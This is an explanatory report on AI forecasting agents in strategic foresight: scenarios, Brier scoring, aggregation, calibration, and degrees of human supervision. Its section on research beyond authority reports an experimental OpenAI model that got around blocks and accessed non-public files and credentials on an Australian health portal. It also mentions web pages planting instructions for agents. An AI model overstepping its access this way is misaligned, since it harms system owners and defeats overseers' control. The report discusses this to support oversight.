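# AI agents in strategic foresight and human oversight of their recommendations

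## What is strategic foresight, and what does an AI agent add to it?

Strategic foresight is the structured study of several plausible futures to inform decisions that organisations have to make now. Governments use it to plan for pandemics, trade disputes or new technologies, and companies use it to decide where to build or whom to depend on. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. They read widely, argued about what might change, wrote accounts of possible futures and advised the decision-makers. AI agents, which are software systems that plan their own research and use tools such as web search, can now do much of it, including giving the advice, with little human direction. A person still has to act on that advice and answer for the result. How well they can do so depends first on what the agent has delivered, because foresight work yields several products that need different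 checks.

### Foresight and forecasting

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defines foresight as "insight into how and why the future might be different from the present" in *Section 200* (2025) of Circular A-11, its instructions to federal agencies on budgets and planning. OMB names environmental scanning, trend analysis and scenario-based planning as methods for preparing an agency for multiple possible futures. The UK Government's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025) has much the same aim, resilience to a range of possible futures.

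Forecasting is different from strategic foresight. A forecast gives a probability, or a range of values, for an outcome that someone can later check. For example, "There is a 20% chance that the March delivery will be late" is a forecast that can be checked by April. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future. Planners use scenarios to test their plans and usually don't assign them probabilities. In a January 2026 interview with Federal News Network, Robin Champ, a co-founder of the Federal Foresight Advocacy Alliance who used to run strategy and foresight at the US Secret Service, quoted Circular A-11 as warning that foresight "is not the same as forecasting". The foresight entry in the 2025 edition doesn't contain that sentence, but practitioners commonly make the same distinction.

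Many outcomes are predictable enough to plan on, so the US Office of Personnel Management's *Strategic Foresight* draws the line between prediction and foresight too sharply when it calls accurate prediction "a fiction" in a complex and uncertain world. The National Academy of Public Administration lists demographic trends, available budgets and routine demand for services as predictable. In its account, ordinary strategic planning relies on predictions from such known factors, foresight varies the assumptions about unknown ones, and policymakers need both. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) makes a similar distinction. Prediction suits a system whose parts and interactions people understand well enough to expect one likely outcome. Where several distinct outcomes are possible, foresight gathers information about each and includes a discussion of which would be desirable,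 a question no forecast can settle.

The difference also affects what counts as success. Champ's best example of foresight in government is Project Evergreen, the scenario planning that the US Coast Guard has run for more than two decades. The Coast Guard wrote five scenarios in 2005, and she finds that each sounds a little like 2020 or 2021. That is weak evidence of skill, because five broad scenarios will resemble some of what happens in most years, and a scenario without a probability can't be scored for accuracy. *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies* argues more convincingly that the exercises prompted the Coast Guard to pay more attention to the long term and to act earlier, though it concedes that the return on such efforts is often hard to measure.

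### A supplier that might fail

To illustrate the methods, suppose a manufacturer cannot ship anything without one component, which it buys from a single foreign supplier. Like the manufacturer, a health ministry that gets a medicine from one overseas plant depends on a supplier it does not control. OMB's *Section 230* (2025) requires US agencies to identify in their strategic plans the key factors beyond their control that could significantly affect an objective, such as this kind of dependence.

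The work starts with horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of change, which OMB calls environmental scanning. The manufacturer's analysts find that the supplier's auditor has resigned and that legislators in the supplier's country have drafted an export-control bill. Next comes trend analysis, in which the analysts track measurable quantities over time. Delivery times have risen from six weeks to nine over two years, and the supplier's debt has grown faster than its sales. The analysts use these findings to write scenarios that differ in ways that matter for the firm. Finally, they test plans against each scenario. The firm is considering two plans, one to stock enough components for six months and one to add a second supplier, which would need a year to get ready.

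| Scenario | Six months' stock | Second supplier, ready after a year |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden export ban lasts two years | Production stops after six months | Production stops at once if the ban comes in the first year; later it continues |
| The supplier goes bankrupt and reopens after four months | The stock covers the gap | A gap of up to four months in the first year; none later |
| A larger customer gradually takes over the supplier's capacity over 18 months | The shortage arrives some months later | The second supplier fills the shortfall |
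| Supply holds, but demand for the product falls | Unused stock loses value | The firm has paid for capacity it does not need |

Neither plan works in every scenario. If the firm adopts both, it remains exposed only to an export ban that begins within the next six months, but both plans are wasted in the fourth scenario. The analysts can reach that conclusion without estimating any probabilities. Champ describes the exercise as working out which decisions hold up across all the futures an organisation should be ready for. To decide how much to pay for the protection, the firm also needs forecasts of how likely the bad scenarios are.

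### From a model to an agent to several agents

The simplest AI aid is a language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text and writes a reply to a prompt. If an analyst asks it what could go wrong with the supplier, it lists possibilities based on its training and whatever the analyst has pasted in. The analyst then decides what to look up.

With an agent, the software makes that choice. OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) compares existing definitions. According to the OECD's summary of that paper, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, AI agents perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, use tools as needed to achieve specific goals, and adapt to changing inputs. An agent with the goal of assessing the supplier might search a company register, find a parent company that nobody had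 mentioned, look up the parent's loans without being asked, and revise its estimate. A forecasting agent is an agent of this kind that returns a forecast with reasons.

The OECD reserves the term "agentic AI" for larger systems, in which several co-ordinated agents divide up a task and pursue complex objectives over extended periods with minimal human supervision. In the supplier case, one agent could scan trade news in several languages while another counts how often comparable firms have failed, a third drafts scenarios and a fourth checks them for weaknesses. This division of labour makes errors harder to trace. If the scanning agent mistakes a draft bill for a law, the drafting agent receives a tidy summary that already contains the error. *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), by the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, describes the person's remaining role as setting the goal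 and the boundaries "rather than directing each step".

For foresight the first gain is volume. An agent can repeat every morning a scan that a team could afford twice a year, and it can draft thirty scenarios where a workshop drafts four. Offices may well want the help. Kara Cunzeman, another co-founder of the Alliance, said in the same January 2026 interview that it had found 33 US government organisations with a formal foresight practice in 2024 or 2025, and that about 73% of them had lost funding, staff or influence. (The Alliance campaigns for foresight and found the offices largely through its own contacts, so the percentage is only indicative.)

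The other change, less obviously a gain, is that an agent can go from the first search to the final advice in one run, with no handovers between people. In the older arrangement, one group scans, another estimates, a third advises and an executive decides, and each handover gives somebody a chance to ask where a claim came from.

### Signal, forecast, recommendation, decision

It helps to pull that single run apart again, because people often take one of its products for another.

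A signal, such as the auditor's resignation, is an observation that may mark the start of a change. A reviewer can check whether the auditor resigned and whether the source is reliable. Checking what the scan missed is much harder, because the reviewer would have to run a separate search. A signal also has no probability attached. Auditors resign for many reasons, so a manager who takes the resignation to mean that the supplier is going under has made a forecast without noticing.

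Suppose the agent forecasts a 20% chance that the supplier will stop deliveries for more than 30 days within the next 12 months. A person can check the wording of the question (such as whether partial deliveries count), the evidence, and the agent's past accuracy on similar questions.

A recommendation is advice on what to do, and it combines forecasts with a judgement of what outcomes are worth. Say a long stoppage would cost the manufacturer €30 million, and a second supplier would cost €4 million and prevent the whole loss. If the probability of a stoppage is 20%, the expected loss is €6 million and the second supplier is worth paying for. It isn't worth paying for at 10%, when the expected loss is €3 million. The break-even probability is 4/30, or about 13%. This assumes that the firm cares only about average cost. If a €30 million loss would bankrupt it, the directors could reasonably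 pay for protection at 5%. They would accept the agent's forecast and disagree only with the value assigned to survival in its recommendation. A reviewer therefore has to check the costs, whose losses count and which options the agent left out, and an expert on the supplier's finances may be the wrong person to do this.

The decision comes when someone with authority commits the organisation, for instance by signing a contract with the second supplier. Others can examine whether that person had the power to refuse, and enough time and information to use that power. Software permissions also matter, because an agent that can place orders can turn its own recommendation into a decision.

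### Three degrees of supervision

Human oversight means that people can understand, question, change or stop what an AI system does. Organisations can arrange it in at least three ways, which differ in when the person can act.

When a person must approve every step, the agent proposes each search, source or calculation and waits for approval. A reviewer who knows the industry can stop it from relying on a five-year-old credit report before that report affects the assessment. But an assessment may take hundreds of steps, and approving them all uses up most of the time the agent was supposed to save. Approving every step also fits poorly with the OECD's description of agentic AI as designed to run with minimal supervision.

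Under monitoring with power to intervene, the agent works while a person watches and can pause or redirect it. This works if the person can follow what the agent is doing and intervene in time. Several agents working in parallel produce more activity than one person can read, so in practice the person relies on alerts, and someone has to decide in advance what triggers them.

Reviewing only the final output takes the least work. The reviewer sees the forecast or recommendation together with its rationale, the agent's written reasons. This may be enough for a desk study if the agent keeps a log the reviewer can open. But it comes too late to prevent anything the agent has already done in the world. If the agent e-mailed the supplier's other customers to ask whether they were worried, the e-mails themselves may have worried them, and reviewing the report can't undo that.

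An organisation can mix these. The manufacturer might let the agent search freely, require approval before it contacts anyone outside the firm, and have a director review the recommendation.

### How to score a forecast

The forecast is the only one of the four products with a standard numerical test, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed for weather forecasts. Brier wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that meteorologists had argued about verification for more than half a century, and that one of their main difficulties was agreeing on a scale of goodness.

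The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across many forecasts. Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect and 1 the worst possible. Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline.

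The tutorial notebook *Brier Score* calls the measure "strictly proper", which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability she believes. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p. If an event has a true probability of 80%, an honest forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.16. An exaggerated forecast of 95% has a worse expected score of 0.1825, even though it scores better when the event happens.

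Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. In the supplier case, if events to which the agent gives a 20% chance happen only 10% of the time, the true probability is below the 13% break-even point and the firm is buying protection it should have declined.

Besides good calibration, a forecaster needs resolution, the degree to which its forecasts separate cases that turn out differently. If 5% of comparable suppliers fail each year, an agent that answers 5% for every supplier will be well calibrated but will never help anyone tell a sound firm from a shaky one. *Brier score composition* (van Gelder, 2015) works through an example with seven forecasts, of which five came true, a base rate of 0.714. It sorts the forecasts into two bins. All three events with forecasts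 in the 70s happened, as did two of the four with forecasts in the 60s. Resolution is the average squared difference between the share of events that happened in each bin and the base rate, weighted by the number of forecasts in the bin, which here is 0.061. An agent that always says 5% has a single bin, whose failure rate is the base rate, so its resolution is zero.

Seven forecasts are far too few to judge a forecaster by, and a single forecast is even less useful. Suppose the agent gives an 80% chance that the supplier will keep delivering, and the supplier stops. The score is 0.64, which looks terrible, but an accurate forecaster who says 80% will see the event fail to happen one time in five, and this may be that time. The outcome does carry a little information. If a rival agent had said 40%, it would have given the stoppage a 60% chance, three times the first agent's 20%, so an observer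 who had trusted both equally should now favour the rival by three to one. That is far from proof, since one event can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Even ten independent forecasts at 80% are weak evidence, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see six or fewer come true about 12% of the time. With a hundred such forecasts, sixty or fewer would come true less than once in ten thousand attempts, so that result would be strong evidence of poor calibration.

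Scoring also assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Pérez-Ortiz warns of self-fulfilling forecasts, and a forecast that a supplier will fail could easily become one. If word gets out that an AI system has predicted the failure, the supplier's customers may leave and its bank may call in the loan. A forecast can also prevent the failure it predicts. If the manufacturer reads the warning and pays the supplier's invoices early, the supplier may survive, and a useful forecast then gets a bad score.

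The manufacturer's directors have to approve or reject the recommendation before they know whether the supplier will fail. Even afterwards, that single outcome will be weak evidence of whether the forecast was sound. They could judge the forecast better by the agent's record on many similar questions and by how it arrived at this number.

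## How does a forecasting agent get from a question to a recommendation?

A forecasting agent reaches its estimate in several steps, and a mistake in any of them can affect its recommendation. For example, the health ministry that gets a medicine from one overseas plant wants to know whether to spend $2 million on a reserve stock.

### Turning a worry into a question

The worry may itself come from an agent that scans for signals. The agent repeats a set of searches on a schedule, drops anything it has already reported, groups articles about the same event and ranks the rest by relevance. The ministry's staff have to choose how sensitive the filter should be. If the agent reads 2,000 articles each morning and wrongly flags 1% of them, the staff get 20 false alarms a day and will probably stop reading them. A stricter filter reduces false alarms but can also miss the early signs of a change,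 which are often faint.

Suppose the scan finds that inspectors have reported contamination at the plant. A question suitable for forecasting would be "Will the plant deliver less than half of our order in any of the next 12 months, according to our warehouse records?", which specifies an event, a deadline and a source that will settle the answer. "Is our supply safe?" is too vague to forecast because it doesn't define "unsafe" or set a deadline. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for people and bots, gives its own bots a standard prompt with separate sections for the question, the background, the criteria that decide the outcome and the fine print.

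A precise question can still be the wrong one. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander tried an agent from the company FutureSearch. He was curious about a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, so he asked how likely the US rate of colds was to halve by 2040. The agent answered 7%, and a human superforecaster answered 5–10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the wording.

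One of the agent's reasons was that the US has no routine count of colds, so a real halving would be hard to demonstrate. Part of the other 93% may therefore be the chance that colds do halve but nobody can prove it, and a donor would probably care little about the missing proof. The project could also cut colds by 40% and still count as a failure, or colds could halve for an unrelated reason. The 7% is therefore not an estimate of the project's chance of success.

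### Dividing the research

Within two minutes, FutureSearch's agent had started three subagents, each handling part of the work, and had read 16 websites. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, and cited 212 sources.

GreeneiBot2, the bot that won the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament for bots, also runs several research processes side by side. According to its maker, it uses one service for news, another for longer research reports, and a language model with web search. It also has "link assistants", which take screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question and pass them to a model to read. This guards against the simple but serious error of forecasting something slightly different from what the official source will report. Metaculus relays this description but doesn't claim that any part of it explains why the bot won.

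*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie et al., 2025) describes a different arrangement, built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents each research the whole question without seeing the others' work. This takes far more computing than splitting the question by topic, but it provides a check. If the ministry's system has one subagent for regulation and that subagent misreads the inspection report, no other part of the system will look at the report. With ten independent agents, some of the other nine will probably read it correctly.

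Even ten agents can all overlook the same thing if they run on the same model. Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that some startups therefore combine models from different firms and have the models investigate parts of a question, then debate the answer.

### Finding evidence

A simple system writes a few search queries and forecasts from the results, while an agent can base each new search on what it has just found.

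Alur and colleagues measured how much search helps. On ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions, their system had a Brier score of 0.1230 without search. The weakest search method lowered it only to 0.1217, while an agent that chose its own queries and used the better search service reached 0.1140. Search mattered much more on 64 questions from live prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it, worse than if it had answered 50% to every question. The sample is small, but the gap is very large, and it is explained by the underlying model's training data, which ended more than a year before the events.

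An agent that gathers more evidence also gathers more bad evidence. Some sources are wrong or out of date. Others may be deliberately misleading, since anyone who would gain from the ministry's reaction can publish something for the agent to find. For example, a rival manufacturer could publish a false story that the plant is about to lose its licence. A misleading page can also contain instructions to the agent, which it may follow if its designers haven't guarded against this. Human reviewers can't easily catch these problems afterwards. The forecast took five minutes, but checking 212 sources at two minutes each would take about seven hours.

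Double counting is harder to spot because every article may be accurate. Suppose the ministry starts with a 10% chance of a stoppage, or odds of 1 to 9. The agent then finds a report of staff leaving the plant, which is three times as likely to appear if a stoppage is coming as it would be otherwise. The odds rise to 3 to 9, or 25%. If three newspapers carry the same agency story and the agent treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds by three for each one and reaches 27 to 9, or 75%. A prediction-market price is also counted twice if the agent uses it in its forecast and the ministry then averages that forecast with the market price.

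Some designers have tried to correct for slant in the news. FiveThirtyNine, an early system built on GPT-4o, adjusted its estimates for the negativity and sensationalism of news sources, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*. That might stop the agent from overreacting to an alarming headline, but it doesn't stop the agent from counting three copies of a sober story as separate evidence.

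Another retrieval error affects the tests that builders use to improve their agents. A builder can give an agent a snapshot of past data, ask it about something that has since happened, then change the instructions and try again. This works only if the snapshot contains nothing from after its date. Alur and colleagues asked a search service about a chess player as of July 2024, and it returned his results from December 2024 and January 2025 because it had read the current version of a web page. They estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained some information from after the cutoff date, and their checks suggest that this hardly affected their scores. But with another model they tried, which had appeared to be the best of all, 17% of the news queries leaked later information, affecting 57% of the questions. If a vendor quotes a score from past questions, the ministry should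 ask how the vendor checked for leaks.

### Research that goes beyond its authority

An agent can also get accurate information without authorization. In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model gained access to non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model a research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, and that the model was supposed to answer it from published statistics. The company was training and evaluating the model internally, without the full safeguards of its public products.

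Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the model had trouble getting the figures and then took unauthorised steps that exposed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to individual patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent met blocks and found a way around them. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI conceded that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

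The model wasn't making a forecast, but forecasting agents do the same kind of research and run into the same obstacles. The ministry's agent might look for the plant's full inspection file and find that the regulator hasn't published it. If the agent obtained the file anyway, its forecast would probably improve, so a reviewer who judged only the forecast's quality would have no reason to object. Before the research starts, the ministry has to restrict what the agent can access, and it has to keep a log of what the agent does access.

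### Base rates, rationales and scenarios

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable cases. The difficulty is deciding which cases are comparable. Suppose that 5% of plants making this type of medicine have a long stoppage in a given year, but that three of the ten plants with a recent contamination report had a long stoppage. An agent that starts from 5% and an agent that starts from 30% can read the same news and still make very different forecasts. The smaller group resembles the ministry's supplier more closely, but with only ten cases the true rate could easily be 15% or 50%.

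According to Metaculus, the maker of the bot that won the second-quarter 2025 tournament dealt with this by having it write two reports. One covers historical rates (the "outside view"), and the other covers what is particular to the case (the "inside view"). Keeping the reports separate makes the bot less likely to neglect the historical rate because of a vivid detail.

Human experts get base rates wrong too. When Metaculus asked whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl, its professional forecasters gave a probability of 78% and the bots gave 20%. He didn't attend. According to Metaculus, the professionals relied too much on his attendance in the previous two years and his association with Donald Trump. One miss at 78% is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but two years is a very short history to extrapolate from.

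Next the agent writes its rationale. The standard Metaculus prompt has the model write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, a scenario that leads to No and a scenario that leads to Yes. It includes a reminder to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. The model gives its probability last. Because a language model produces text in order, the reasons it has already written can influence the probability, but they don't necessarily determine it.

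The Yes and No scenarios are only a few sentences long and concern a single outcome. To draft scenarios for planning, an agent has to vary several things at once. It could take two uncertainties, such as whether the plant passes its next inspection and whether neighbouring countries restrict exports, and write a scenario for each of the four combinations. The ministry can test its plans against these scenarios and write new forecasting questions about their turning points.

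Assumptions about value can enter here without anyone noticing. If a draft titled "Managed adjustment" has hospitals rationing the medicine for three months, the agent has already judged that much rationing to be tolerable. A reviewer who checks only whether the events are plausible will miss that judgment.

### Combining several runs

If the ministry asks an agent the same question twice, it may get different answers. Alur and colleagues attribute this to runs that miss a key fact, runs that rely too heavily on a wrong base rate, and randomness. Most systems therefore make several forecasts and combine them. In 2025, Metaculus's standard bots searched once, made five forecasts from the results and submitted an aggregate.

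Suppose three runs give the ministry a 20%, 30% and 60% chance of a stoppage. There are at least three reasonable ways to combine them:

- The median is the middle value, 30%.
- The mean is (20 + 30 + 60)/3, or about 37%.
- The log-odds average converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), and averages the logarithms. The odds are 0.25, 0.43 and 1.5, and their natural logarithms are −1.39, −0.85 and 0.41. The average is −0.61, which converts back to odds of 0.54 and a probability of about 35%.

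The methods differ mainly in how they treat outliers. If the highest forecast had been 95% instead of 60%, the median would still be 30%, but the mean would rise to 48% and the log-odds average would rise to 56%. The median is safer if extreme forecasts are usually mistakes, but worse if the run that produced the extreme forecast is the only one that found the decisive document.

In tests by Alur and colleagues, the method of combining runs made almost no difference across many questions. With ten runs per question, the median had a Brier score of 0.1138 and the mean 0.1140, compared with 0.1182 for a single run (lower is better). Averaging helps because the Brier score penalizes large errors heavily. If one run gives 0% and another gives 100%, their average of 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome, while picking one of the two at random scores 0.5 on average.

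Adding more forecasts stops helping fairly soon. When Metaculus combined bots from its spring 2026 tournament, starting with the best, teams of two to ten did about equally well, and larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined. Averaging also can't remove an error that every run shares. If all ten runs use the same false story about the plant's licence, their forecasts will agree but be wrong. The maker of the best-placed open-source bot in that tournament tried to reduce this risk by including a model whose forecasts correlate weakly with the others'.

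This arithmetic does not explain why one run produced a forecast of 60%. Alur and colleagues found that having another model read and weigh all the forecasts was less accurate than taking a simple average, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They did better with a supervisor agent that lists where the runs disagree and searches for facts to settle those points. Its revised forecast replaces the mean only if the agent reports high confidence in the change. This version scored 0.1125, slightly better than the 0.1140 for simple averaging. For the ministry, the list of disagreements may be more useful than the gain in accuracy, since it shows a human reviewer which points to check.

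### Correcting the probability

Language models also tend to hedge. Alur and colleagues found that the models' forecasts are too close to 50%, so an event with a true probability of 85% might get a forecast of 60%. In one mild example, they asked OpenAI's model o3 whether a swimming world record would survive the next month. The record had stood for 14 years, and o3 calculated about a 0.13% chance of it being broken in any given week. It still lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns.

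Asking the models to hedge less had little effect, so the Bridgewater system applies a formula to the final number. The formula, a form of Platt scaling, turns a forecast p into

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

which amounts to raising the odds to the power a. With a = 1, nothing changes. The Bridgewater team uses √3, or about 1.73, a value they took from earlier research so as not to tune it to their own test questions. In the ministry's case, odds of 0.54 become 0.35, and a forecast of 35% becomes 26%.

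| Method | Runs of 20%, 30% and 60% combined | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 30% | 19% |
| Log-odds average | 35% | 26% |
| Mean | 37% | 28% |

On ForecastBench, the correction improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, more than the supervisor did. But it pushes every forecast away from 50%, including those on the wrong side. If a stoppage is in fact more likely than not, moving from 35% to 26% makes the forecast worse. The value of *a* also has to suit the model. The same correction would make a model that hedges less than o3 overconfident, so the ministry should recheck the setting whenever the vendor changes the underlying model. The ministry should at least know whether a forecast is raw or corrected.

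### Updating on news

The ministry's forecast can go out of date within hours. Alur and colleagues give the example of a market on whether the AI model Grok 4 would come out before the end of 2025. On 27 June, Elon Musk announced a release just after 4 July, and the market's probability jumped to 95–99%.

Most news is less decisive. Suppose the ministry is working with a 35% chance of a stoppage, and the plant then passes a new inspection. If passing is three times as likely for a plant that will keep delivering as for one that won't, the odds of a stoppage fall from 0.54 to 0.18, and the forecast falls to 15%. The forecast should also fall as time passes without a stoppage. If the risk is the same every month, a 35% chance over 12 months becomes a 19% chance over the remaining six months if the first six pass without one.

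An agent that runs every morning may treat yesterday's inspection report as fresh evidence and adjust for it again. Starting from scratch each time avoids that mistake, but the forecast can then vary randomly between runs, so a move from 33% to 37% may not reflect any new evidence. Before anyone reacts to a change, the agent should be able to identify the new fact that caused it, and staff can rerun the agent on the old evidence to see how much the forecast varies without new information.

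### From a probability to advice

So far the agent has produced only a forecast, and the Bridgewater system and the tournament bots stop here. To reach a recommendation, the agent or a person still has to add the costs and values.

The break-even calculation is the same as for the manufacturer's second supplier. If the $2 million reserve would fully prevent a $10 million loss, it pays for itself when the risk is above 20%, so at a forecast of 35% it is worth buying. If the loss is only $4 million, the break-even point rises to 50%, and at the same forecast the reserve is not worth buying.

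Both loss figures could describe the same stoppage. The ministry might pay $4 million for emergency supplies from elsewhere, while patients whose treatment is late suffer harm that it values at another $6 million. Deciding whether to count that harm, and how much to value it, is a value judgment that no forecasting record can support. If the ministry doesn't supply a figure, the agent has to assume one, perhaps from an article that covered only purchasing costs. The agent would then recommend not buying and give a sound probability as its reason, when the recommendation actually depended on leaving out the $6 million.

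The technical choices can also reverse the advice. With a $10 million loss, all three uncorrected forecasts in the table are above the 20% threshold. After the correction, the log-odds average and the mean are still above it, but the median drops to 19%. An engineer who chose the median and the correction months earlier, for good general reasons, would have changed the recommendation from "buy" to "don't buy" without knowing about the ministry.

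The calculation also assumes that the reserve prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, because part of the stock expires, the threshold doubles to 40% and the reserve is no longer worth buying at a probability of 35%. Estimating how much the reserve would help requires a causal forecast, which predicts what an action would change compared with not taking it. Alur and colleagues tested their system only on yes-or-no questions about whether something will happen by a certain date, and they caution that it doesn't remove the need for human oversight where the stakes are high. Astral Codex Ten points out that a user can ask an agent for a causal estimate even though nobody will be able to grade the answer properly afterwards. The agent's advice may therefore rest on a number with no track record.

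The agent may also have left out a better option. Suppose a smaller reserve costs $500,000 and prevents half of the $10 million loss. At a 35% chance of the loss, the full reserve saves an average of $1.5 million after its cost, and the smaller one saves $1.25 million. At 26%, the smaller reserve saves more, $0.8 million compared with $0.6 million. A reviewer can't discover this from a report that lists only "buy" and "don't buy".

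The agent could instead report the break-even loss and leave the valuation to the ministry. If the probability of a stoppage is 35%, the full reserve is worth buying when a stoppage would cost more than about $5.7 million. At 26%, the threshold rises to about $7.7 million. Officials who know how the last shortage affected patients can debate those figures without understanding log odds.

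## Which governments and companies use such systems, and how closely are they supervised?

The manufacturer and the health ministry are fictional, so every detail of their methods is visible, but real users disclose much less. The public evidence consists mainly of one survey, interviews with start-ups that sell forecasts, and official announcements. It shows that AI assistants are common in foresight work, but includes few details about agents and even fewer about who approves their output.

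### What practitioners reported in 2025

In mid-2025, the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight experts from 55 countries in government, business, universities and civil society. The Forum published the results that November in *AI in Strategic Foresight*. About two-thirds already used AI in their work. Of those users, 69% applied it to trend analysis or clustering (grouping related signals), 63% to scenario development and 60% to horizon scanning. Fewer used it for forecasting, and the share was highest in civil society, at 33% of AI users.

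About half of the experts (51%) used off-the-shelf products such as Copilot and ChatGPT, 12% used customised tools and 32% used a mixture. One specialised tool in the survey, a platform for the "persistent, autonomous reconnaissance of global supply chains", would suit the manufacturer well.

The Forum and the OECD distinguish three levels of use. They place most experts at the simplest level, where people ask AI to gather, organise and summarise information for one task at a time. This speeds up the work by about 10–15%, but someone who knows the subject still has to analyse the results carefully. At the next level, practitioners use AI to suggest scenarios from documents they upload and to look for weaknesses in their plans. At the most advanced level, which the Forum and the OECD call "very rare", an organisation builds AI into its whole foresight process, from framing the question to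 presenting the results. They mention agents only at this level, saying that experts were experimenting with them, and don't report how many people used them.

Moving from one level to the next also changes how much supervision happens by default. A person who uses a chat assistant sees every answer, because she has to type the request and copy the reply into her report. If an agent instead passes the documents it collects straight to another program that drafts scenarios, the organisation has to decide who will look at what.

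Few organisations seem to have written such rules by 2025. Only 27% of the AI users in the survey, or about 30 of roughly 110 people, said that their organisations had formal ethical guidelines. The sample is small, and guidelines are an imperfect measure of supervision. A foresight unit with no AI guidelines may still require its director to approve every report, and an organisation with guidelines may have no approval rule.

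When users described their concerns, 30% mentioned unreliable, shallow or unoriginal output, and 12% mentioned hidden sources and reasoning, which took so much effort to verify that foresight work became auditing. Civil servants also had to keep confidential documents out of AI tools, so an agent working for the health ministry might have to assess the medicine supply without access to the ministry's own stock records. Only 53% of public-sector respondents thought they had the relevant AI skills, compared with 93% in the private sector, though these self-ratings may partly measure confidence.

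Among people who had used AI for foresight, 43% rated it highly useful or essential, compared with 16% of those who hadn't. The Forum and the OECD conclude that experience with AI makes people value it more. But people who expected AI to be useful were also more likely to try it, and a single survey can't separate the two effects.

The experts came from the OECD's Government Foresight Community, the Forum's Global Foresight Network and the Dubai Future Foundation's professional network. They are probably better informed about new methods than a lone planner in a small ministry, so the survey may overstate how common AI was in foresight generally. AI is probably more common in foresight now than the survey found. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*, reports that the US defence department went from about 80,000 AI users to 1.5 million in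 the year to May 2026. That count covers all kinds of AI tools and doesn't show how many people use agents for planning.

### Uses on record in 2026

Reports from 2026 describe more ambitious systems, but they are at very different stages.

| What the system produces | Who reads it | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for trading | Hedge funds and trading firms | In use, according to the sellers |
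| Scenarios of changes in regulation | A large American company | In use, according to a press report |
| Unspecified work by a forecasting company | The British government | Extent unknown |
| Summaries of public information | Analysts at 18 US intelligence agencies | In use |
| Draft judgements, edits and quality checks | CIA analysts | Planned |
| Options and recommended courses of action | US military commanders | Launched in June 2026, extent of use unknown |
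| Scenarios of emerging risks | Analysts and policymakers in Europe | Pilots planned |

### Forecasts for sale

Hedge funds have been the most eager buyers of AI forecasts. Veniamin Veselovsky of the start-up Preseen explains that funds move fast if they think they can make money, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a report by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times. In the same report, Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the London start-up Mantic, says some customers already use Mantic's system when making trading decisions.

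Trading suits these systems because a fund can make many small bets, learn fairly quickly whether the forecasts are good, and limit its stake in each one. A ministry deciding whether to build a reserve stock has none of these advantages. Neither founder says whether a trader approves each trade or whether some forecasts feed directly into automated trading.

Mantic has also looked for customers outside finance. When it launched in August 2025, it advertised forecasts of supply-chain disruptions, geopolitical shocks and competitors' moves, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025). A year later, AFP reported that Mantic was giving a large American company likely scenarios for regulatory changes in its sector and had also worked for the British government. The word "likely" suggests that the scenarios come with probabilities, which would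 make them closer to forecasts.

AFP names neither the company nor the government department, and "worked for" could mean anything from a single trial to a daily briefing. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) quotes no customer, and Mantic declined to name any. The article attributes the claim that some companies and government agencies have integrated the technology to Aaron Rosenberg, an investor who sits on Mantic's board and gains if people believe it. The claim is plausible, but we can't tell from it which decisions the forecasts have influenced or who approved them.

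Yann Riviere, a human forecaster at Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he treats the company's AI as another professional forecaster who helps him improve his predictions. This is a demanding form of review because Riviere can make the forecasts himself. Customers who buy forecasts because they lack that skill can't check them in the same way.

Low prices make close review even harder. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. Scott Alexander's forecast cost $8, and at that price $10,000 would buy 1,250 forecasts. Reviewing them for 15 minutes each would take one person about eight weeks of full-time work. Shevlane says the most advanced systems can also write their own questions, so a customer may not choose what to ask.

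### Public foresight in Finland and the EU

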